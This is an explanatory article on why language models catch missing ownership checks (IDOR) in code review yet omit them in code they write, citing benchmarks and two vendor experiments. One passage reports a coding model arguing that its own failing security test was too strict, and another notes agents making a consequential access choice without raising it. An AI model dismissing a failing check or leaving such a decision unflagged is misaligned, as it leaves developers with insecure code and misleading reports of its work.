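# Why language models flag missing ownership checks in review but leave them out of code they write

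## What an ownership check does and why generated code can lack one

An insecure direct object reference (IDOR) is a flaw in a web application that lets a logged-in user reach someone else's record by supplying its identifier. The server looks up the record without checking that the user owns it or has permission to see it. The flaw is also called broken object-level authorization. Yang, Kang and colleagues note in *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) that it ranks first under that name on the list of API security risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

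An ownership check prevents the flaw, and it is often a single comparison. A language model asked to audit an endpoint (the code that answers one kind of web request) will often point out that the check is missing, but it may leave the check out when asked to write the endpoint with no mention of authorization. This could happen because the request didn't specify who may read what, because the model had enough information to work out the rule but didn't raise it, or because the model can't write the check properly even when given the rule. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

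### One request and two queries

Take a web application that stores private documents for its users, among them A and B. A is user 1 and B is user 2. Document 41 belongs to A, so its row in the database has a 1 in the column `owner_id`. The application offers the route `GET /documents/:id`, where `:id` stands for whatever number the browser puts in the address. A developer could write the lookup behind that route in either of these ways:

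```sql
-- selects by identifier alone
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = :id;

-- also requires the owner to match the session user
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = :id AND owner_id = :session_user_id;
```

B signs in and requests `/documents/41`. The server reads B's session cookie, finds a valid session for user 2 and runs the lookup. With the first query, the database finds row 41, and the server sends B the text of A's document. With the second, the database looks for a row whose `id` is 41 and whose `owner_id` is 2. No such row exists, so the server returns a 404, as it would if document 41 did not exist. When A makes the same request, the session user is 1 and both queries return the row.

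B needed no special skill to do this. Even if the site never showed B a link to document 41, B could still request it by number. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software flaws, gives a similar example in its entry *CWE-639*. An invoice search page lists only the current user's invoices, but an attacker can bypass the page and request another invoice by number. The developer in the example had guarded against SQL injection, in which hostile input changes the query, but that precaution doesn't control whose invoice is returned.

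The second query works only if `:session_user_id` comes from the server's own record of the session. If the handler took the owner's number from the address or the request body, B could send a 1 and get A's document. MITRE's *CWE-863* describes a medical-records program with this kind of fault, which trusts a role stored in a cookie that the user can edit.

### Authentication, authorization and the CWE numbers

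B passed the login check because authentication, which establishes who a user is, correctly identified B. Authorization separately determines what an identified user may do, and to which records. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. For the private documents, that means the `owner_id` of r must equal u. Of the two SQL queries, only the second includes this condition.

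Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse because the words look alike and developers shorten both to "auth". Requiring users to log in protects user A's documents from strangers, but not from other people who have accounts. Yang and colleagues use a language model to list the checks in an endpoint, and their instructions tell it that "authentication alone is not a check".

Their definition of a sufficient check has four parts. The check must apply to the authenticated caller, concern the object that the request reaches, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read does not allow deletion. It must also come before the access takes effect, on every path through the code. A read takes effect when the data leaves the endpoint, so a handler that fetches row 41, compares its owner with the session user and refuses if they differ is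 as sound as the second query. Applications also use permission functions, role restrictions, and checks on a parent object that its children inherit.

Code can appear to check ownership without restricting access. Yang and colleagues found an endpoint in a business-intelligence platform that deletes personal access tokens, which scripts use to log in. Before deleting a token, the code calls a permission function and stops if the function denies permission. But it passes the caller's own user ID as the token owner's, instead of using the ID stored with the token. Every caller appears to own every token, so any user who learns the ID of another user's token can delete it.

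Three CWE numbers can apply to a missing ownership check. CWE-639 is authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, the closest match to IDOR. CWE-862 is missing authorization, where the program performs no check, and CWE-863 is incorrect authorization, where it performs one wrongly. The categories overlap. MITRE files CWE-639 under CWE-863, although the invoice example for CWE-639 contains no check at all. MITRE's example for CWE-862, a message board that lets any logged-in user read any private message by number, is practically the same bug. MITRE adds that OWASP uses "IDOR" more broadly, to include path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder), and that the relation between IDOR and broken object-level authorization needs more study. A count of one CWE number is therefore a rough guide to how often ownership checks are missing.

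### Why one user is not enough for a test

Suppose the developer now tests the route.

| Request | Query by id alone | Query by id and owner |
|---|---|---|
| A requests document 41 | document | document |
| A requests document 999, which does not exist | 404 | 404 |
| A visitor with no session requests document 41 | login required | login required |
| B requests document 41 | A's document | 404 |

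The first three rows need only one account, and both versions pass them. When A requests documents and every document in the test belongs to A, the condition on `owner_id` is always true and filters nothing out. More tests of this kind would give the same result. The fourth row needs a second user, and here the two versions give different results. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends testing with at least two users who own different objects, which also saves the tester from guessing identifiers.

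Functional tests tend to follow the description of what the code should do, and "returns the document" doesn't cover cases where B should be refused. So a developer can run a thorough test suite and still ship the first query. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap between working code and secure code across many flaws. It gave six coding agents (language models that read files, edit code and run commands) 450 tasks drawn from 150 real vulnerabilities, and graded the results with hidden functional tests and hidden attacks. Depending on the agent, the code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both the tests and the attacks on only 16.4% to 25.1%. In the access-control scenarios, the pooled rate for passing both was 18.3%, though that figure does not isolate ownership checks.

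### The same query in a shared wiki

The same code could instead serve a company wiki, where the documents are pages that every employee may read and `owner_id` only records who created each one. If B requests page 41, B should get it. Because permitted(u, r) holds for every signed-in user, the first query is correct, and the second is a bug because it hides from B every page that B did not create.

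Duarte and colleagues make the same point about an invoice handler, which would be correct, unchanged, in an application where invoices are shared documents. This, they say, is also why two static analysers, programs that search source code for known patterns of error, found none of the 30 access-control flaws in their benchmark. MITRE warns that a tool which flags every absent authorization check may raise false alarms, since some functions are open to all users by design. It also notes that authorization flaws can arise when somebody moves a single-user application to a setting with many users, in which case the first query would become wrong without anyone editing it.

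Even when documents are private, the query alone is weak evidence that an ownership check is missing. The code might compare the user with the owner two lines later, or in a layer that runs before the handler, so a claim that the check is missing is a claim about the whole application. Evidence of the intended rule is also scattered. It might be in a neighbouring route that lists only the session user's documents, a table of sharing permissions, or a sentence in the product description. A column called `owner_id` is only a hint, because a wiki that lets every user read every page can have one too.

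### Reviewing a handler and writing one

A model asked to "Review this handler for security flaws" might report that any logged-in user can read any document. If the same model is asked to "Write a handler for GET /documents/:id that returns the document as JSON," it might write the query it would have reported in review. Only the first request asks the model to look for security flaws, which helps explain the different responses.

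Someone who asks for a security review tells the model what kind of problem to look for and gives it finished code to inspect. The reviewer can see that the user controls the identifier in the address, then trace it to a query that doesn't check the owner. A model writing the code has to think of a second user unprompted, because the task description mentions one at most. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) includes an example of this difference. Perplexity received a one-sentence description of "a simple login page that allows a user to change their email" and produced code that used plain-text passwords. The reviewer then examined that code against a list of twelve CWE categories.

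Mistakes also have different consequences in review and in generation. If a reviewer reports a missing check and the documents are meant to be shared, the developer loses a minute dismissing the report. If a writer adds the owner condition to the wiki, the page breaks for everyone except its author. Leaving the condition out of the private application breaks no functional test unless a test involves two users. So a model that was 60% confident both times that the documents were private could reasonably report the problem in review and omit the check in generation. The contrast between review and generation doesn't by itself prove that the model knew the rule and failed to use it.

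Some of what Wu and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation. Their security experts read 20 failed attempts per model. Kimi-K3 treated the functional description as complete and added nothing that it left out. When its own tests found a security anomaly, the model sometimes argued that the test was too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to allow access by default where the specification was ambiguous. Review also has limits. When Yang and colleagues showed their model the token-deletion endpoint and asked it to find authorization flaws, it reported none.

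### Three gaps and how to tell them apart

A specification gap exists when the request and its context do not settle which users may reach which records. An elicitation gap exists when the model can infer the rule and implement it, but does so only when something draws its attention to it. A capability gap exists when the model fails to apply the rule correctly even after somebody has stated it. To separate them, one can ask for the same endpoint three times, in fresh sessions, and vary only what the prompt adds:

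- a neutral prompt: "Write GET /documents/:id, which returns the document as JSON";
- the same with a general cue that names no control: "Make sure the code is secure";
- the same with the rule: "A user may read only the documents they own."

Each version then goes through the two-user test. A model's output varies between runs, so the results should be rates over many attempts, but the table simplifies them to pass or fail.

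| Neutral | General cue | Rule stated | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | no gap |
| fail | pass | pass | elicitation gap |
| fail | fail | pass | specification gap, or a cue too weak to close an elicitation gap |
| fail | fail | fail | capability gap |

The middle rows need careful interpretation. A model that adds the owner condition after the general cue may have inferred the rule from the context, or it may just add owner conditions whenever the prompt contains the word "secure". Running the same cue on the shared wiki would distinguish these cases, because an owner condition is wrong there. To interpret the third row, we have to check the context. If the other routes in the project already restrict documents to their owners, the rule was available and the model missed it. If nothing in the project shows whether access should be restricted to owners, the model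 lacked the necessary information, and even a better model would have had to guess or ask.

Wu and colleagues tested a general security reminder on other flaws by rerunning four agents with one added sentence, which asked for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks that passed both kinds of test rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, by 15.6 points for Qwen3.8-Max, by 16.9 points for GLM-5.3, and by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the added sentence names no control, the gains are good evidence of an elicitation gap. The tasks that stayed insecure are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that models still lack secure-coding knowledge, which may be right for some flaws. But the reminder hardly helped where the defence depended on which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse, and in those cases a model could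 know how to withhold a field without knowing which one. Only a run with the rule stated could separate the two explanations.

A general security reminder does not always help either. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed. On BaxBench, a benchmark of generated server applications, a generic reminder helped reasoning models but not others, and another comparison across five models found no significant drop in the total number of vulnerabilities.

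*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) includes a middle step between the cue and the rule. Its generic reminder asks the agent to follow good security practice, and two further settings add guidance on CWE categories to that reminder. Such guidance can greatly narrow the search, but a prompt that mentioned CWE-639 would identify the kind of mistake to avoid without specifying whether B may read document 41.

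Explicit requirements seem to help where a general cue to write secure code has failed. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a paper on browser extensions, the standing instructions told the models to make the extension work "correctly and securely", but the models still wrote insecure code. Explicit requirements, such as validating the source of inputs, led to better practice. But some of those prompts also included secure code examples, which gave the models part of the implementation as well as the rule.

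A model can leave out an ownership rule even when the prompt states it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written access policies into Rego, a language for authorization rules. In a single attempt with no further structure, the model omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that contained one. One recurring error was to replace "the assigned nurse" with anyone who had the role of nurse. These were policy files rather than web endpoints, but the equivalent error in the document application would be a handler that checks only that the caller is a registered user when the prompt says that only the owner may read a document.

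## Six document portals that shared one missing check

A model can also leave out an ownership check when nobody has stated a rule about access. In Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), three models each built a document portal twice from the same prompt. One of the three, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, then reviewed all six applications and reported that each had an IDOR that let any logged-in user open documents other people had uploaded. In *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, an issue of Datadog's security newsletter, Maher (2026) credits the experiment to Datadog's Kennedy Toomey. Toomey also tested the applications with a code scanner that Datadog sells.

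The prompt did not specify whether the documents were private, so this is not a clear case of a model flagging a missing check in review after leaving it out of the code it wrote.

### The prompt and the six builds

Toomey ran Sonnet 5 in Claude, Composer 2.5 in Cursor and GPT 5.5 in Codex. Each model ran once in default mode, where it starts coding right away, and once in plan mode, where it proposes a plan and waits for approval. When plan mode offered a choice, Toomey took the recommended or top option.

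The prompt mostly listed technologies and features. The technologies were JavaScript, a PostgreSQL database, session cookies and JSON Web Tokens (signed tokens that a server issues at login and later accepts as proof of identity). The features were login, multiple user roles, password reset, search, file upload, comments and profile editing. One line described the product, a small "document portal" in which "users log in, upload files, search documents, comment, and admins manage users". The prompt contained nothing about who may open a document or about deleting one.

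Each agent started in an empty folder and was told not to refer to files outside it, so it had no existing code to consult, only the prompt. Toomey intervened only by sending package installations through Supply Chain Firewall, an open-source tool that blocked vulnerable packages in four of the six builds. This improved the dependencies but did not affect who could read a document.

### Which routes checked the user

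The table sets out what Datadog Security Labs reported for each build.

| Build | No ownership check on | Permission check on |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, default | viewing, downloading | deleting a document |
| Composer 2.5, default | viewing, downloading, commenting | none described |
| GPT 5.5, default | viewing, commenting | deleting |
| Sonnet 5, plan | document access | changes, through a function called `canModify` |
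| Composer 2.5, plan | viewing, downloading, commenting | deleting a comment |
| GPT 5.5, plan | viewing, downloading, commenting | none |

In Sonnet 5's default build, the routes that show and download a document send it without checking that the requester owns it, although the route that deletes a document does check. GPT 5.5's default build is similarly inconsistent. In Composer 2.5's plan-mode build, the reading routes check only that the document exists, although the function that deletes a comment checks who is making the request. Toomey recommends copying that check to the reading routes.

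The prompt never mentioned deletion, so the models added both the feature and the restriction on their own. Several of them therefore derived some authorization logic, which is evidence against Toomey's conclusion that, without a formal requirement, "models appear unable to autonomously derive necessary authorization logic". A model that compares the user with the owner before a deletion could presumably do the same before a read, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain the missing check, at least in the Sonnet 5 default build.

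Toomey attributes the missing check in the Sonnet 5 plan-mode build to the code's structure. The `canModify` check is a private helper inside individual controllers (the modules that handle requests), so nothing forces a new route to call it. Moving it into shared middleware, code that runs before the handlers, is sensible because it would make the check harder to forget. But the name `canModify` suggests that the function decides who may change something, so the agent may have left it out of a reading route by oversight or because it meant reading to be open. Shared middleware would apply a rule more consistently, but someone would still have to decide who may read.

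The findings rest on Sonnet 5's review and Toomey's account of the code, which doesn't describe a test with two users. The open access is probably real, since the descriptions of the routes are specific, but such a test could easily have confirmed it. Datadog's static analysis was little help. It produced 29 findings for Composer 2.5's default build and none for Sonnet 5's plan-mode build, although Sonnet 5's review reported the IDOR in both.

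### What plan mode asked about

Neither Sonnet 5 nor any other model asked who may read a document in this portal, though the task left this open and plan mode should be a good place to ask. Anthropic tells developers that Claude asks clarifying questions when a task has several valid approaches, and that these questions are especially common in plan mode.

Sonnet 5 asked how to split the deployment, which frontend framework to use, and which backend framework and object-relational mapper (a library that turns operations in code into database queries) to pair with it. GPT 5.5 asked about hosting. The prompt specified GitHub Pages, which can't run the portal's server, so the model recommended hosting only the frontend there. Datadog Security Labs shows no question from Composer 2.5.

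GPT 5.5's question shows why some gaps get attention and others don't. A build that follows the hosting instruction exactly will fail, so the agent has to deal with the conflict. Without a rule about who can read documents, the code still runs, but it shows them to anyone who requests them.

The instructions for plan mode may contribute. Ronacher (2025) outlined Claude Code's, which tell the model to understand the request, design an implementation, check that the plan matches the original request and clarify any remaining questions with the user. Toomey's prompt doesn't mention who may read which documents, so a plan can match it without mentioning that either. The model could ask the user about access only if it noticed the omission.

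Toomey also gave plan mode less input than Anthropic recommends. In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, engineers start with an approved specification, let Claude interview them, and revise the plan until they are happy with it. Toomey started with a feature list and accepted the suggested answers. An engineer who knew what the portal was for might have spotted the missing rule while reading the plan. But Toomey was interested in people who build software without knowing much about security, and many of them would probably accept the recommended options too.

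Plan mode did change other parts of the applications, for better and worse. GPT 5.5's default build could send a live password-reset token to whoever requested the reset. Its plan-mode build fixed that but introduced a race condition in which people registering at the same moment could gain administrator rights. Composer 2.5 did worse with a plan. If the operator forgot to set a secret key for signing login tokens, the application used one written in its source code, so anyone who knew that key could forge an administrator's token. That is a much more serious flaw than letting users read other people's documents. Toomey found no meaningful correlation between plan mode and more secure code.

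Each combination of model and mode ran only once, so the comparison is weak. If plan mode led models to include the ownership check in 60% of builds, all three plan-mode builds would still omit it about 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064), assuming independent runs and the same rate for each model. The experiment is decent evidence that plan mode doesn't reliably prevent the omission, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

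Runpod Labs' *is plan mode worth it?* compared the two modes on a larger scale, with 22 coding tasks and five runs per mode, and found that planning didn't improve accuracy. It wasn't a security test, but it shows how misleading the result from a single task can be. Planning raised the score on one task from 41 to 59. On another, a variant that cleared the conversation after planning and before coding lowered the score from 95 to 78.

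The experiment also can't separate the effects of the models from those of the tools that ran them. Endor Labs tested GPT-5.5 in two coding tools, where it produced working code on 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. The difference in security was smaller, 23.5% against 20.1%. Toomey's GPT-5.5 builds were made in Codex, so the results may not apply to the model in other tools.

### The security hardening step

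Sonnet 5's plan included a security hardening pass just before end-to-end verification, and no other build visibly had one. The finished application still let any user open any document.

Toomey credits this step with improving the build. The application had rotating login tokens, limits on repeated login attempts, and protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile website makes a signed-in user's browser send a request. But the Datadog Security Labs account is inconsistent about what planning added. Toomey writes in the analysis that Sonnet 5's default build had no forgery protection or rate limits, although the earlier description of that build lists both. The default build applied forgery protection to every route that changed data, while the plan-mode build covered only the routes for managing sessions. This makes it hard to tell how much the hardening pass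 improved the build.

A developer could add the defences in the plan-mode build, such as a limit on login attempts, without knowing whose documents the portal holds. An ownership check requires a decision about who may open which documents in this particular application, and a task headed "security hardening" doesn't include that decision. Wu and colleagues' general security reminder had a similar limitation. But Toomey doesn't show what the agent did during the pass, so it may have considered document access and chosen to leave it open, or never considered it.

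The verification step also missed an ordinary bug. The download link didn't send the login token that the server required, so downloads failed even for a document's owner. An owner would discover this on the first click, but the missing ownership check would produce no error, and a user with a valid token could still get around the broken link by sending the request directly.

### Shared or private documents

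After finding the same flaw six times, Toomey went back to the prompt and saw that it hadn't limited users to their own files. Toomey took this as a missing security constraint and suggested the wording "documents must be only visible to their owner". That would be a reasonable rule for a portal, but it would also be reasonable to let every signed-in user read every document and allow only its uploader or an administrator to delete it.

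Under the second rule, it is correct to check permission for deletion but not for reading, as in a shared library of company policies. Sonnet 5's default build does this, so its check looks half-finished only if the documents are private.

The prompt contains some evidence that documents were meant to be shared. It specified comments but no way to share a document with chosen people. If only the owner could open a document, nobody else could comment on it, except perhaps an administrator. Yet the reviewer listed open comment routes as part of the flaw in four of the six builds. Adding an owner-only check to those routes would satisfy the reviewer but make comments nearly useless.

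Another hint is that the setup script in Composer 2.5's default build created a "viewer" account. Datadog Security Labs mentions the account only because the script gave it the wrong password, and Toomey doesn't describe what a viewer could do. But if viewers could read and not upload, as the name suggests, they would own no documents and so couldn't view any under an owner-only rule.

There is also a case for privacy. A "document portal" could be where an accountant's clients collect their tax papers, and letting every client read every file there would be a serious breach. Leaving a private portal open also does more harm than restricting a shared one too tightly. Users who can't open shared files will soon complain, but confidential files may leak before anybody notices, and no later fix can recall them. So a careful developer who didn't know which kind of portal this was would restrict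 reading or ask.

The agents made a consequential choice without pointing it out. This is a better criticism of the six builds than Toomey's, because it holds even if the owner had wanted documents to be shared. But the experiment gives much better evidence that the agents failed to raise an open question than that they forgot a known rule.

The missing check is most naturally read as a specification gap, because the folder was empty and the prompt fit two opposite rules. It could still be an elicitation gap if the words "document portal" and a login page were enough to imply privacy. Toomey could have helped distinguish the two by adding the suggested sentence to the prompt and rebuilding the applications, but reports no such run. Toomey planned to test security prompts and skills next.

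### Sonnet 5 as the only reviewer

Toomey audited all six builds with Claude's code_review skill, running on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had also written two of the builds, one without a plan and one with, and in both it reported a flaw in its own code.

In the other four, Sonnet 5 criticises code by Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5. They are evidence that Sonnet 5 isn't the only model that allows open reading, and that it objects to open reading in applications with quite different structures. They don't show whether Composer 2.5 or GPT 5.5 would have objected. Toomey didn't ask GPT 5.5 to review its own build, so it might have reported the missing check, or it might have taken the same routes for those of a shared document library.

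Anthropic's *Commands* lists `/code-review`, which looks for correctness bugs, separately from `/security-review`, which looks for security vulnerabilities. Toomey names only `/code-review`, so Sonnet 5 seems to have raised the access problem without being asked specifically to check security, which makes the contrast with its own builds more striking.

It also makes the missing specification more of a problem. A correctness bug is a departure from what the code should do, and nobody had specified who should be able to read the documents. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the local version of the command now runs in a subagent, a separate worker with its own context window. Even a reviewer that had the original prompt would have found no rule about read access in it. To report an IDOR, Sonnet 5 had to assume that the documents were private.

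The code may have led to that assumption. A reviewer that sees an ownership check on deletion but not on reading can easily take the difference for a mistake, since developers often protect one route and forget the next. Or Sonnet 5 may treat any lookup by a user-supplied number as a flaw unless it finds an owner check nearby. Either approach would catch many real bugs but would also produce a false report on a shared library.

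Toomey's results fit at least two explanations of the two Sonnet 5 builds. Sonnet 5 may have inferred from the start that the documents were private but failed to apply this when writing the code. Or it may have had no consistent assumption about access, and defaulted to open access when building a portal and to privacy when looking for bugs.

Sonnet 5's consistency across six reviews doesn't help to choose between them, because a reviewer that always assumes documents are private would be just as consistent. Sonnet 5 also isn't an obvious choice of reviewer. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found it an easy upgrade for writing code but "more of a tradeoff" for reviewing it. Model reviewers can also miss real flaws of this kind, as Semgrep (2026) reported in a comparison that favoured its own product.

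### Reviewing the same code with sharing declared

The experiment lacks a control that would be easy to add, namely a review of the same six applications with a statement that sharing is intentional. The statement could read, "Every signed-in user may read and comment on every document. Only the uploader or an administrator may delete one."

In Claude Code, the ownership rule can go in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions. Anthropic says the local `/code-review` command follows this file but ignores `REVIEW.md`, which holds instructions for the hosted review service. A matching set of reviews could use a `CLAUDE.md` that limits each document to its owner, and a third set could leave the rule out, as Toomey did.

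If Sonnet 5 stopped reporting open reading when the file declared documents shared, but kept reporting it when the file declared them private, it would be responding to the stated rule. Its original reports would then reflect what it assumes when no rule is stated. If it still reported the flaw when the file declared documents shared, it would be objecting to a pattern in the code regardless of the application's rules, and we could learn little from its reports about how it understood this portal.

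A drop in reports could also mean that the declaration made the reviewer less likely to report access control problems in general. To check, an experimenter could remove the permission check on deletion from one copy of the code. With sharing declared, a good reviewer should still report that anyone can delete a document, but not that anyone can read it.

The rule would have to be precise. An example `REVIEW.md` file from Anthropic includes an instruction to check that database queries "are scoped to the caller's tenant", meaning the customer organisation the user belongs to. This works well for keeping two companies' data apart, but if everyone in the document portal belonged to the same company, a query could meet that requirement and still let each employee read every other employee's files.

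Each version would also need several reviews. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* advises users of its model-based auditing tool to run it more than once on the same code, because a second run can give entirely different results. The effort setting should stay fixed. At low and medium effort, Claude's command reports only its highest-confidence findings, and at higher settings it may include less certain ones. If the user doesn't type a level, the command reuses the last one typed, even from an earlier session. An experimenter who forgot this could change the setting between two sets of reviews and mistake the result for an effect of the declaration.

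## Upload handlers written with and without one sentence on compliance

The prompt for Toomey's document portal did not specify whether users should see each other's files. The answer is much clearer for a handler that stores people's personal data. In a study published in August 2026 by researchers at Vanta, which sells compliance software, three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) each wrote such a handler twice, once from a neutral prompt and once with an added sentence that called the data sensitive and subject to SOC 2. Auditors use SOC 2 to assess how companies protect customer data.

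With the neutral prompt, two of the three models wrote a download endpoint that served files without checking who was requesting them. None did when the prompt included the sentence on compliance, although that sentence mentions neither downloads nor permissions. An elicitation gap would produce this pattern, but the evidence on ownership checks comes from only six handlers.

### What the added sentence could supply

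The study covered four tasks: the upload handler, a login service, a command-line tool that puts files in Amazon's S3 storage, and a Terraform module (code that sets up infrastructure) for a hosted database. Each model did each task once per prompt, starting from an empty folder, for a total of 24 outputs. The researchers scored the outputs against yes-or-no checklists tied to SOC 2's criteria, with 12 items for the upload handler. They finalized the checklists before generating any code and checked every failure by hand.

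Each pair gives the same model the same task, with and without the compliance sentence. The sentence names no specific control, so it works like the general cue in the three-prompt test. If a model reliably restricts downloads only when the sentence is included, it could already do so without being told the rule. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) proposes stating the requirements themselves, which would be closer to the prompt that states the rule in that test.

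But besides drawing attention to security, the compliance sentence indicates that the data is sensitive, which bears on who should be able to read it. If the prompt without that sentence left it unclear whether the files were confidential, part of the improvement could come from this added information about the application.

I doubt that this explains much of it.

The neutral task already involved personal data, and it is hard to think of an application that should let any visitor list every user's name and email address. The compliance sentence also leaves part of the access rule unspecified, such as whether support staff may read an uploaded file.

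### What the upload handlers did

| Model | Score, neutral prompt | Score, with the sentence | Access flaw under the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 50% | 92% | download endpoint with no authentication or ownership check |
| Opus 4.8 | 50% | 100% | unauthenticated download, and an endpoint returning every stored name and email |
| Opus 5 | 75% | 100% | neither of these |

These flaws let a visitor download a file without an account, whereas B had to log in to exploit the IDOR in the earlier examples. A developer could find the problem by testing without a session and wouldn't need a second user.

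This also makes the omission harder to interpret. A handler that doesn't identify its users can't compare them with a file's owner. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may have overlooked the ownership rule, or they may have assumed that someone would put a login in front of the upload code. Even with a login, the code would still lack an ownership check.

Fable 5's neutral handler had a worse flaw in the same file. It turned on debug mode in Flask, a Python web framework. Debug mode opens an interactive console when the program hits an unhandled error, and on a public server, an attacker could use that console to run any code.

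Yet the handlers avoided two other problems. A common flaw in upload code is to trust the filename that the user sends, which can let an attacker write outside the intended folder. Each of the six handlers instead cleaned the filename or stored the file under an identifier that the server generated. None wrote a user's email address to its logs, although the researchers had put roughly even odds on at least one doing so.

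With the SOC 2 sentence, the models added encryption of stored files, a check of each file's actual content, a way to delete old files, and a bearer token for each document. A bearer token is a secret string that the server requires before it releases the file. If B requests A's document without the token, the server rejects the request, so the handler now restricts access to each record. But the token doesn't identify who is using it. If A forwards it or it leaks into a log, B can use it to open the document.

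A token per document makes sense in a handler without user accounts, where a comparison with `owner_id` would need a login system first. This choice suggests that the models fitted the protection to the code they were writing, rather than just adding a standard owner check on seeing a word like "sensitive". A control case like the shared wiki, with files that everyone may download, would test this better. But the scoring only adds credit for protections that are present, so it wouldn't penalize an unnecessary token there.

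### How far a general cue reaches

The sentence helped most on the tasks where the neutral scores were lowest.

| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 tool | 47% to 87% | 47% to 93% | 50% to 100% |
| Upload handler | 50% to 92% | 50% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| Database module | 77% to 100% | 77% to 100% | 88% to 100% |
| Login service | 86% to 86% | 79% to 86% | 86% to 89% |

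The researchers summarise the gain as 23 to 50 percentage points, but that range leaves out the login service, where Fable 5 didn't improve. No login service included a way to close the accounts of people who had left, with or without the sentence. Fable 5's and Opus 4.8's versions also lacked support for a second login factor under either prompt. But in the database module, the sentence added three obscure settings that were missing from every neutral version.

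The researchers' explanation is that the database settings belong to a resource the model is already configuring, while a second login factor goes beyond how the model interprets "write a login endpoint". Restricting a download seems closer to the database case, because the handler already has a download route and the model only needs a reason to check who may use it.

Models from other companies also respond to general cues. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave 96 tasks, each requiring a new server application, to agents running Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Adding one sentence that asked the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities substantially raised the share of applications that passed both functional and security tests for all three models. The tests covered incorrect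 authorization in 14 of the 24 underlying scenarios, but the result combines it with six other kinds of flaw.

Security instructions don't always help much. In *Broken by Default* (2026), they lowered the average vulnerability rate across five models only from 64.8% to 60.8% and hardly affected memory-allocation flaws. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than the models Vanta used.

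A general cue also depends on the model identifying the relevant risk. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested that step by asking agents to name the relevant CWE categories before writing code. The agents had difficulty identifying the risk, and their code worked less often than with a generic reminder. Those tasks came from real software projects, where the danger may be hard to spot. The risk that strangers might download the files is fairly obvious in a short handler for personal data. Vanta's result may therefore overstate how well the same sentence would work in a large application.

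### Controls that are part of normal code

Vanta's researchers think models add a control without being asked when such code normally includes it. All the login services hashed their passwords, and the database modules turned on storage encryption, which takes one attribute in the resource's definition. The S3 tools left out protections that require separate calls after the bucket (S3's term for a storage container) is created. A program that skips those calls is shorter and still works.

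The upload handlers fit this account well. A developer writing upload code has to decide what to do with the filename, so safe handling can become part of the usual code. But the developer can write code that returns a file without deciding anything about who is asking for it.

The researchers formed this explanation after seeing the results from four tasks, and they call it an untested hypothesis. The reasoning could become circular if they call a control normal because the models included it. A fairer test would be to count how often each control appears in public code of the same kind, then predict which ones the models will leave out.

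The gap between the S3 tool and the database module, which suggested the explanation, is also smaller than it looks. Amazon has encrypted new buckets by default since January 2023 and blocked public access to them since April 2023, so two of the protections counted as missing were already in place. Crediting them raises the neutral S3 score of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from 47% to 60% and cuts the gap from 30 points to 17.

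Wu and colleagues tested six models from several companies and reached a similar explanation. Their agents avoided memory-safety flaws most often, and the defence against these is usually a small check inside the code being written. They produced working and secure code in 34.3% of those attempts, compared with 0.7% where the defence was to withhold certain information. In one task, Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stopped when a list was empty, which was the check that the original software lacked. The model did not discuss the danger anywhere in its transcript, and it seems to have added the check because that is how such a loop is normally written.

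In Wu and colleagues' tasks on ownership checks (CWE-639), 98.4% of attempts worked, but only 19.8% were also secure. The rate for SQL injection was almost the same, at 19.4%, even though the standard defence, keeping user input separate from the query, is among the most common security habits. If normal coding practice were the whole explanation, the rate for SQL injection should have been much higher. The comparison is rough, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities and had only seven scenarios for CWE-639 and eight for SQL injection.

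The explanation also doesn't account for why Opus 5 avoided the open download under the neutral prompt when the other two models, writing the same kind of code, didn't. Perhaps the newer model has learned different habits or is better at detecting what a request leaves out.

If the explanation is right, changing the tools could work better than reminding the model. The researchers suggest a wrapper that creates private, encrypted buckets by default. An ownership check is harder to build into a library, because the library can't determine who should see a document. But it could raise an error whenever code tries to fetch a record without specifying which user is asking.

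### The empty folder

The researchers also caution that the model may have taken the task for a quick example, because the folder was empty, with no project history or instructions. A model could reasonably leave protections out of an example that it would add to a live service. Fable 5's debug mode fits this reading, since developers often use it while trying things out on their own machines. If so, the SOC 2 sentence would work partly by indicating that the code was for a real business.

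On this account, the model's omissions come from a wrong inference about the situation rather than a missing rule, and the neutral scores understate how well it would do in an established project. The same doubt applies to Toomey's six portals, which also began in empty folders.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of surrounding code by having agents write the same application in a folder with no other applications, beside secure ones, or beside insecure ones. The existing applications had no functional connection to the new one, and the prompt didn't mention them. On average, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 4.4 percentage points higher beside secure applications than in the folder with no others, and 3.4 points lower beside insecure ones.

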